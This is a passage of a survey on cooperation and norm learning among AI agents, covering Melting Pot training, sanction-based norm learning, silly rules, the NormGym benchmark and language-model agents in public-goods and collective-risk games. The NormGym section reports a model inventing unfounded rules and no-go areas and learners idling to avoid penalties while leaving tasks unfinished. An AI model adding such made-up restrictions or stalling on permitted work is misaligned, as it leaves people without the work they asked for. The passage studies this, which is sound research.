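The top two teams also owed their places to excellent results in a few games and did very badly in others. In an analysis of eight teams, the overall winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game and used several measures of welfare, including some that count the background players. They also suspected that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones. Their next contest used language-model agents instead, and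 *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* presents its results.

### Training with partners who have different preferences

If groups do badly among strangers because everyone in them behaves alike, more varied training partners, like those that led Weis and colleagues' agents to cooperate, should help. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, created variety by giving the training partners different attitudes to other players' rewards. Each partner maximised

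r cos θ + r̄ sin θ

where r is its own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others. An angle θ of 0° makes an agent purely selfish. At 60° it values the others' reward 1.7 times as much as its own, and at 75° 3.7 times as much. At −15° it is spiteful enough to give up 1 point if that costs its partner 4.

Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents with these angles in two-player versions of the stag hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, and then froze them. A new, selfish agent learned by playing against all four. For comparison, another agent trained against four frozen selfish partners. Both then faced Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners, including cooperators, defectors and several kinds of tit-for-tat player. They also ran the experiment in a five-player game about eating mushrooms, some of which benefit only the eater and some only the others. The scores again run from 0 for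 the worst agent to 1 for the best in each scenario:

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners | One of the selfish partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

In the stag hunt, the selfish partners never hunted stags, so an agent trained with them learned not to hunt either. The agent trained with varied partners tended to hunt with hunters and play safe with the rest. It also learned to adjust to its partners in Chicken, going straight against those who swerved and swerving for those who didn't. This earned it more against unconditional cooperators, but its average was lower because most of the test partners usually went straight. A different selection of partners could have reversed the order.

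In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to defect against everyone. The four partners had different preferences, but each had learned either to cooperate or to defect, regardless of what the other player did. Defecting is the best response to either kind of partner, so variety among such partners gives a learner no reason to cooperate. Weis and colleagues' pool also contained other learners, which change their behaviour in response to the agent's.

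All the agents trained in this way defected against every test partner in the prisoner's dilemma, yet their scores differed by several hundredths, which Madhushani and colleagues could not explain. The advantage of 0.02 in the stag hunt is smaller than that difference, so the change in the agent's behaviour is better evidence than its score.

In the mushroom game, varying the training partners' skill helped more than varying their preferences. Adding earlier, less capable versions of the partners raised the score from 0.619 to 0.764 with varied partners and from 0.612 to 0.846 with selfish ones, possibly because an agent that has only met experts does not know how to respond to a beginner.

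### Learning about strangers from recordings

All these agents could practise in the game for as long as their designers wanted. A robot in a care home could not learn through thousands of trials that might upset the residents, so it might have to learn from recordings instead. *Molten Pot*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this kind of learning with five of Melting Pot's substrates, 47 scenarios and about a terabyte of recorded play.

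Unfamiliar partners are harder to deal with when an agent learns from recordings, because these show only how the partners reacted to whoever was playing at the time. The agent cannot test how they would have responded to other actions. By contrast, Lerer and Peysakhovich's drivers had only 20 observations of the group but could practise without limit in a simulator.

The benchmark has three settings. In the first, an agent learns from recordings of a single scenario and then plays with the same kind of partners. In the second, the recordings come from every scenario of a game, and the agent has to cope with all the partners without being told which ones it is facing. The third and hardest setting uses separate scenarios for training and testing, so the agent meets partners or social situations that were not in its recordings.

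Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), which announces a talk by the researcher Claude Formanek, describes a "social robustness gap" in four standard algorithms for learning from recorded data. The algorithms could earn high returns, but they often failed when the social situation changed, for instance when an agent had a new role or its partners demanded more cooperation before they would reciprocate. In Clean Up, an agent might learn from bots that help as soon as one other player cleans, and then meet bots that wait until two do.

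## Tests of whether agents can learn a group's norms

In Melting Pot's berry game, a visitor can benefit from the local convention without noticing it. A test of norm learning therefore has to penalise mistakes, and in most such tests the penalty comes from the group's sanctions.

Sanctions also help an observer distinguish norms from habits. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI system that has to learn arrow-making by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm afterwards. According to ethnographers, they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips in one season and used nine. A system that kept only the steps an arrow needs to fly would leave out much of this work and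 break the group's rules. The best evidence that these are rules is the treatment of the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

### Agents that learn what their group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed a reinforcement learner to attend to sanctions. In their games, agents punish each other with a zapping beam. Sanctions are public, so whenever one agent has another in range, every agent finds out what the potential punisher could see and whether it fired, and not firing counts as approval.

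Each agent uses this record to train a separate neural network that predicts from a single image whether a zap will follow. The agent earns a small bonus for zapping when the predicted probability is at least one half, and a penalty when it is lower. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the size of the bonus. The agent therefore gets a bonus for punishing as the group does, but none for complying. It learns to comply because it loses time and points when other agents zap it.

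Because nobody tells the agents which acts to punish, the classifier learns from whatever pattern of zapping arises in early, mostly random play. The bonus then strengthens that pattern.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games. The first is a sixteen-player version of the berry game, in which a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mixture of three colours. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green. The agents all benefit from agreeing on a colour, but they disagree about which one, and they would all rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, which makes free riders easy to spot. The second game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which the agents have to concentrate on cleaning the same kind.

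The comparison group was the same learners without the classifier and the bonus. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the agents with classifiers on average got one colour to fill more than half the field and earned more as a group, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. Over ten runs of the cleaning game, they concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more. They zapped each other about as often as the ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how they used their zaps.

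The outcome varied a good deal between runs, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. A rough calculation from the game's rules shows why such a norm could last. If everyone eats whatever grows, agents get a third less reward on average from an all-blue field than from an all-red or all-green one, but more than twice as much as from an even mixture.

In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, because when it kept learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell back. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier receives no more examples of it and loses the ability to recognise it, so the behaviour can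 return.

A frozen classifier cannot adapt when a group's norms change, and one given a single image can detect only violations that leave a visible trace. The agents had also developed their norms together, so none had to join an established group as a stranger.

### When a pointless rule helps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call many of the Awá's arrow-making customs "silly rules", meaning rules that bring no direct material benefit to others when someone follows them. Dress codes are another example. Speed limits, by contrast, are important rules, because other people are safer when a driver obeys them. Silly rules take effort to follow and enforce, so it is puzzling that they are common.

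Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members of a group learn whether others are still willing to enforce rules. In their model, each of 100 members either always punishes violations or never does. When an important rule applies, one member is the potential victim and another is a bystander. If the bystander is a punisher, the would-be offender complies and the victim gains 1 point. Otherwise the victim loses 1 point. When a silly rule applies, the victim's score does not change, but the victim still finds out whether the bystander is a punisher. Members can leave permanently and receive 0 from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the others are punishers.

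Suppose that 60% of a group's members punish. A member who has observed 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates the share correctly, and meeting another non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 59%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a shock to members' confidence, which left the estimate at 60% but gave it the weight of only two observations. After this shock, meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 40%, and the member may leave a group that is worth staying in.

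Silly rules let such a member gather more observations without risking a loss. When nine out of ten interactions involved silly rules, about 75% of the groups lasted long enough for each member to have 250 important interactions, and they still had around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% of members punished, belonging to a group was a net loss, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

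These benefits depend on enforcement taking few points, because punishers give up a small amount in every interaction to signal that they will punish. With 60% punishers, an important interaction is worth 0.1 points to a member on average, since each member is the victim only half the time. If signalling takes 0.02 points, a punisher in a group with nine silly interactions for every important one gives up 0.2 points over ten interactions to gain 0.1. When members already had a reliable estimate of how many others punished, silly rules only lost them points, however few points signalling took. The more silly rules such groups had, the more often they shrank or collapsed.

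The argument also depends on the model's assumption that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. If those who object to someone's clothes would not try to stop dangerous driving, an observer can learn nothing about road safety from their objections.

#### Practice in punishing

Silly rules can also help agents that have not yet learned how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, placed eight learners at a time in a field with 24 kinds of berry. A berry is normally worth 4 points, but one kind is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats it, and each berry the agent eats from then on is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one poisoned it.

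A taboo makes the connection easier to learn because punishment brings a bad consequence sooner. When an agent eats the poisonous berry, the others see it marked by a change of colour. An agent that punishes another normally loses 20 points and its target loses 35, but punishing a marked agent gives the punisher a net gain of 15. Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both that berry and a harmless one.

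Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Those with a taboo first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then became better at catching marked ones. They started to avoid the forbidden berries only when violations regularly led to punishment. Adding the pointless taboo to the useful one helped agents learn. Agents with both taboos spent less time poisoned, and late in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some groups with only the useful taboo went back to punishing indiscriminately, but no group with both did.

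In the version published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues explain that enforcement skills transfer between rules but compliance skills do not. Whichever taboo was broken, an agent has to spot the offender, approach it and aim the beam, so punishing violations of the pointless taboo is useful practice. Learning to avoid pink berries does not help an agent avoid berries of another colour, but each taboo becomes easier to learn once the group punishes more reliably.

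This practice takes a net 20 points from the group for each successful punishment, about as much as the poison takes away over seven berries. In the 2020 experiments, the extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, most clearly in the third and fourth tenths. The advantage tended to be larger when there were more players or more kinds of berry, or when the poison took longer to act, although it did not rise steadily with any of them. A silly rule is more likely to be a net loss if agents can easily identify the danger for themselves.

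Köster and colleagues' game marked every rule-breaker and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so the agents could enforce the rule without inferring what it was.

### NormGym

In NormGym, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, the newcomer has to infer which of 50 arbitrary norms is in force without being told. It enters a simulated café where six to ten agents, including itself, go about their errands. A language model cannot rely on what it has read about real cafés, because they have no such rules.

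The newcomer's own errand has two parts, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each part and loses 20 for each violation, so it gains nothing by breaking the norm. A red cross visible to everyone appears for one step on any agent that breaks the norm. The residents follow a script in which one ignores the norm and the rest obey it, so the newcomer has some violations to watch. Over 200 steps, the newcomer repeatedly writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is.

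The newcomer then takes its last stated belief into six test errands, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar building such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues designed each one so that the shortest route would break the norm. A joint success means completing both parts without a single violation. A route planner that does not know the norm finishes every errand and has a joint success rate of zero. The table gives the joint success rates in the café, in per cent:

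| Type of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human per norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination (16) | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
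| Allocation (11) | Sit in the area for one's shirt colour | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

The models' main difficulty was finding out what the norm was, rather than running the errands or obeying a norm they knew. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success rate more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the rule. In unfamiliar buildings with the same norm, Opus 5 achieved 51.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.7%, so most of what they had learned carried over. Four smaller open models achieved at most 4% in either setting. Later models may do better than those tested.

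The human score of 88.0% counts only the best attempt at each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each person had a 50% chance of solving a norm, at least one out of four would succeed 94% of the time. The result therefore does not show that the average person does better than Opus 5.

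Conventional reinforcement learning did far worse, even with a million practice steps for each norm. Deep Q-learning networks reached nearly all their goals in the café when violations and collisions carried no penalty. With penalties, they waited on about 55% of steps and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the test errands, which avoided penalties but left those errands unfinished. Their joint success rate was 8.0% or 12.7%, depending on the type of network.

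### Learning from one's own mistakes and from other agents

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how closely each newcomer's stated belief matched the real norm at every step. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these ratings. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then stopped improving while still partly wrong, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. They might well have missed a change in the norm after that point, but NormGym's norms do not change.

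The newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent break the norm, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within a distance of six of anyone from another social group. In that time, other agents made 173 such moves in front of it without being sanctioned. It dropped the belief only when one of its own moves was penalised. Every violation in NormGym brings an immediate sanction, so a single unpunished move was enough to disprove the belief. Even in a community that punished only one violation in twenty, the chance of all 173 going unpunished would be about 1 in 7,000.

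A care robot that learned norms only from its own violations would have to offend residents to learn what they object to. Most human participants reported relying either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

Part of the difference may come from how the models receive the evidence. In the prompts Li and colleagues describe, a newcomer's own sanctions appear in the text and in its memory, while the crosses on other agents appear in the image. A model that handles text better than images would learn more from its own mistakes. The memory covers only the last ten steps and up to five earlier sanctions, so GPT-5.6 Sol never had all 173 moves available at once. But at the average rate, ten steps would have contained about thirty of them.

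Real communities would probably give a newcomer less information about their norms than NormGym does. People do not follow a script, and they may disapprove late, in private or not at all. They also expect newcomers to help enforce the norms eventually, which Li and colleagues include in normative competence, but NormGym's newcomer never has to sanction anyone.

### Telling norms from habits

An agent that learns by watching also has to work out which shared behaviours are obligatory. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had handled perfectly, this time giving all the residents an extra habit that carried no sanction, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse with two norms about forbidden doors. In one of these cases it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing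 and right of way.

These success rates do not show whether the model copied the habit, because an agent that pauses after every move can still use the right door. They also do not penalise needless caution. Li and colleagues split the models' final beliefs into separate rules and found that 43% of Opus 5's rules had no basis in the norm or the instructions. In one run, its final beliefs correctly described a queue that bends to the left but also included a compulsory exit route and several no-go areas.

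Wynn and colleagues measured copying directly in a study from October 2026. Their newcomer, the small language model Gemma 3 4B, discusses difficult exam questions with two resident models. The residents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they answer "No response." This sanction is much less informative than a red cross because it does not show which part of the message broke the norm.

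Wynn and colleagues tested newcomers on 48 such norms. Newcomers that had only a record of their last ten discussions rarely learned to comply, even when they ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. They did better when an added module used a language model to rewrite their drafts to match the residents' behaviour, but success still depended heavily on the type of norm and on which model the module used.

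Wynn and colleagues then gave individual residents habits that the group did not enforce. The better a model followed the norm, the more of these habits it tended to copy. In one case the norm required a certain symbol, but the module described the norm as also requiring a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Modules that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat fewer habits, but still copied some.

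Copying everything is a reasonable precaution if it has no drawback and the newcomer cannot tell what the residents objected to. Children also copy pointless actions, but less when copying has a drawback. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told it about the limit, and gave the residents habits that use up many words, such as starting with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the module, the newcomer's accuracy on the questions and its compliance with the norm both fell by more than half. Yet the newcomer could have ruled out some habits from the discussions, because a habit that only one of the two residents has cannot be a condition for taking part.

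### Training for normative competence

Li and colleagues also tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 33 of the norms. They then tested it on the other 17. Training and test norms came from the same four families, so the model might be trained on a norm about leaving by the left door and then be tested on one about leaving by the bottom door.

Before fine-tuning, the model had no joint successes with the held-out norms. The best training combined two exercises, choosing a permissible action and judging whether another agent's move would break the norm, and raised joint success to 7 of 51 test errands (13.7%). Training only on choosing actions led to one success, and training the model to pick the right norm from a list led to two. Training only on judging other agents' moves led to none, but that model, unlike the others, had not first been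 trained on examples of successful errands, so the comparison is not quite fair.

The model improved far more on the exercises. On held-out norms, its accuracy rose from 53.4%, close to guessing, to 79.9% in judging other agents' moves, and from 26.0% to 55.7% in choosing actions. The exercises supplied the history of events and required one decision, whereas a newcomer in the café has to gather evidence as it goes, settle on a belief and act on it for a whole errand. Even after fine-tuning, the models hardly revised their beliefs when they saw other agents comply with the norm or receive sanctions for breaking it.

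## Games between language-model agents

The learners in Anastassacos and Musolesi's small society started with mostly random moves, so their later behaviour came from their rewards. A language-model agent starts with habits from its training, first to predict human text, which is full of people sharing, bargaining and cheating, and then to be a helpful assistant. In the experiments below, its parameters are fixed before it plays, so it can adapt to its partners only by reacting to the earlier rounds recorded in its prompt.

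Cooperation is harder to interpret in language models than in Q-learners. A Q-learner that cooperates has usually learned that cooperating earns more reward. A language model may cooperate for the same reason, or it may split things evenly whoever its partners are. Both explanations predict the same behaviour among copies of one model, so an experimenter has to change the payoffs or the partners to tell them apart.

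### Paying to prevent a catastrophe

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, changed both. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 units, all players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. A player that contributes x units in total can therefore expect to keep

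40 − x if the pool reaches 120, and (1 − p)(40 − x) if it does not.

A fair share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. Whether it is worth paying depends on the risk:

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Expected savings if everyone pays 20 | Expected savings if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 |

The group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below one half and by reaching exactly 120 when it is above one half. At zero risk, contributing only lowers a player's own savings. The same is true at any risk below certainty once the pool has reached the target or can no longer reach it. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

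Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. In 550 of them, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1:

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected savings, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
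| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Best possible play | 0.0 | – | 25.5 |

All the models except Grok 4.20 contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, whether the chance of catastrophe was 10% or 100%. Extreme caution might explain contributing 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but neither caution nor concern for the other players can explain why four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk.

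The share of games that reached the target is a poor guide to how well the models played. Gemini's and Grok's agents always reached it, but Grok's kept only a quarter as much as Gemini's because they went on contributing after the pool was full. Qwen's agents contributed 2 units round after round, then almost all contributed nothing in the last round. Every Qwen group that failed would have reached the target if its agents had repeated their previous move.

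#### What the prompt contributes

The standard prompt described the pool as a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target, and included two hints at an equal split. It did not specify what the agents should aim for. Removing the hints did not lower any model's contributions, and with neutral wording most models still contributed when the risk was zero.

Telling the agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered had a much larger effect. At zero risk, the average contribution fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, while Grok still contributed 36.7. But with the same instruction and a 10% risk, Claude and Gemini again contributed about 20. Only GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions differed clearly between low and high risk, rising from 7.7 units at 10% to 20.1 at 90%.

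Ignorance of the payoffs does not fully explain the models' habits. In separate queries, Huynh and colleagues asked whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target earned more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, yet in the game they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. A cautious player could know the averages and still prefer to pay, so this is weaker evidence of a fixed habit than the payments at zero risk.

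### Scripted partners and mixed groups

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models adapt to others by placing one agent among five scripted partners in 1,000 games. The partners always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4, or copied the group's average. The agent's best response is to contribute nothing if the partners all contribute 0, because it cannot reach the target alone, or if they all contribute 4, because they reach the target without its help. With the other two kinds of partner, its best response is to contribute nothing when the risk is below one half and exactly 20 units when the risk is above one half.

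The agents played the best response in only 186 games, and in all of these the best response was the fair share. No model kept all its units when that was the best response.

The agents did not know that their partners followed a script, so some early payments may have been a sensible way of finding out what the others would do. Payments after the outcome is settled are harder to justify. With partners that always pay 0 or always pay 4, this happens after five to seven of the ten rounds. The average number of units each model paid after that point was:

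| Model | Target out of reach (partners pay 0) | Target already reached (partners pay 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total, so arithmetic errors may account for some of this waste. Three of the models did identify when further payments were pointless. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for an agent that always played the best response.

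Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, with each agent paying exactly its fair share. When a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Exact fair shares left no surplus to cover a missed payment, and when the pool was one round of fair shares short before the last round, Qwen agents paid nothing 92% of the time. Huynh and colleagues calculated that 92% of the 323 failed mixed games with Qwen would have succeeded if the Qwen agents had paid 2 units instead of nothing in the last round.

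Groups of Claude or Grok agents could still fill the pool when a payment was missing, because they paid more than necessary. Grok's overpayment also let other models pay less than their share. GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units alongside five Grok agents, and Claude and Gemini stopped paying once the pool was full.

The results cover only one game, played in English ten times per condition, with one model from each developer. Other tests have found faster adaptation. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of them, and when a partner switched strategy mid-match, the models responded within a few rounds.

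An agent can respond to its partner's moves without responding to the payoffs. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models mostly cooperated unconditionally or played tit-for-tat. Their cooperation hardly changed with the reward for cooperating or the chance of another round, which strongly affects how much people cooperate. A tit-for-tat player reacts to a change in its partner after one round, so it would do well in Singh's test. But it plays the same way whatever the payoffs are, even when the future matters too little for cooperation to be worthwhile.

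A model's beliefs about its partner can also affect how much it cooperates. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own as with a copy of themselves. Copies may therefore cooperate partly because they expect each other to make the same choice, an expectation that can fail with other partners.

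### Many agents of the same type

Groups of people usually include some who always cooperate, some who respond to what others do, and some who put their own gain first. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents vary as much. They used these agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player on a network chose a single move to play against all their neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and every other outcome paid 0. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

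The nine models cooperated at very different rates. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average was closest to that of the human players, so the match in averages partly reflects this choice. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and Llama 4 agents in 29%. Cooperation rates varied much less between agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 between people. When the network changed every round, the standard deviation was 5 points for agents and 21 for people.

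The agents also followed different rules from people. On the fixed grid, agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction to people who had done the same. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that moved at random made the population more varied in most settings, but the agents' rules still did not match people's.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, found even less variety. They had groups of four agents withdraw supplies from a shared store for eight periods. Each agent then stated how much it would take at each of ten levels of withdrawal by the others. Among agents that gave valid answers, 92% of those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 95% on Amazon Nova Pro and 100% on Llama 4 Maverick were of the same cooperative type, which takes less when others take more. None was a free rider, a type that makes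 up about 30% of people in a related but different game.

In another version of the experiment, each agent paid its running costs from a reserve and left the game for good if the reserve ran out. The share of the cooperative type fell to 51% among Nova agents, rose slightly to 96% among Claude agents and stayed at 100% among Llama agents. There were still no free riders.

Downes and colleagues acknowledge that their software granted every request in full, even when the store was empty, so no agent's withdrawals could affect anyone else. The absence of free riders is therefore weak evidence that these models would cooperate in a real conflict of interest. When agents had reserves to maintain, between 22% and 32% of each model's agents went bankrupt, although taking more would have saved them and harmed nobody. They seem to have responded more to the prompt's description of a shared store that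 required restraint than to the payoffs.

All the agents in a condition also had the same prompt, which could explain some of the uniformity. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave their agents simple identities, such as being a student or having a particular gender, they got similar results, though richer identities might make more difference.

A population's uniformity affects whether cooperation can recover after it breaks down. In the gradient-learning models, a few agents that stayed close to tit-for-tat restored cooperation after most others had defected. A population almost entirely of one type may have no such agents.

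### Which types spread under imitation

Agents that do well may gain users when people choose between models. Huynh and colleagues calculated from the payoffs in their recorded games which model would spread if agents tended to copy others that earned more, as in the older imitation models. In a population of six, all the agents play in the same group, and Qwen, which contributes the least relative to the rest of its group, does best. At a risk of 0.9, this selection produces a population that reaches the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

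In a population of 30 whose members meet in random groups of six, Gemini does best at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. This change already appears when the population reaches seven or eight. At a risk of 0.1, Qwen does best in both populations.

A simplified example, not taken from the paper, shows why. Suppose that one agent skips the last payment, so its group ends up with 118 units and misses the target, while all the other agents pay exactly 20. Their expected savings are:

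| Risk | Population | Agent that skips a payment | Average fair-sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 2.2 | 16.9 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 19.8 | 19.7 |

Within a group, the agent that pays less always has higher expected savings, because all members face the same risk of catastrophe. A population of six has only one group, so there are no others to compare it with. In a population of 30, most fair-sharers are in groups that succeed, so an agent that skips a payment does far worse than they do when the risk is high. When the risk is 0.1, missing the target matters so little that the agent that skips still has slightly higher expected savings.

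Fair-sharers also benefit only when there are enough of them. A single fair-sharer among 29 agents that skip the last payment would expect to keep 2.0 units at a risk of 0.9, while the others would keep 2.2. That disadvantage is small enough for chance to overcome. Huynh and colleagues' result held in larger populations and under stronger selection, but it changed when selection was weak or when they removed one of the models.

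#### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, seem at first to have found the opposite effect of size. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and then turn them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for one that served the agent. This produced 9,216 strategies, which could play in large groups without further calls to the models.

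Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a more successful user. After 2,000 generations, the results depended strongly on how many agents played together. In the table, a welfare of 0% is the worst possible total for the group and 100% the best:

| Game | Group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Group-minded agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
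|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Huynh and colleagues kept the group size at six and enlarged the population, while Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups. In both studies, generous agents benefit when some groups contain many more of them than others. If half the agents are group-minded, about one in sixteen groups of four contains only group-minded agents, and these can outperform selfish agents in other groups. Groups of 64 all have nearly the same mixture, so success again depends on who earns more within the group.

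Group size also changes the payoffs in the public goods game. Each unit that an agent contributes doubles in value, and the group shares the result equally. The contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. An agent therefore loses more by cooperating in a larger group, even before imitation has any effect.

These strategies could react to what others did in earlier rounds, but the agents saw only how many others had cooperated. They could not recognise individuals, build a reputation or talk. The benefit of small groups may also depend on people copying whatever earns more, whereas real users have other reasons for choosing a model.

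### Cooperation across generations

Agents can reward cooperation without meeting the same partner twice if they can see how others have behaved. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using models that are now old. Twelve agents began with 10 units each and took turns donating any share of their units to another agent, which received double the amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how much the recipient had given last time, and how that recipient's partner had behaved before that. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

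Donations rose in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in populations of GPT-4o, and changed little in populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash. A randomly chosen Claude agent in the first generation planned to start by donating 40% of its units, and one in the tenth planned to start with 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o agents planned to start with 20% and 6%.

Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of five runs. The average first-generation donation was 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs and 44% and 47% in the others. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of early generosity to take hold, but five runs are too few to locate such a threshold.

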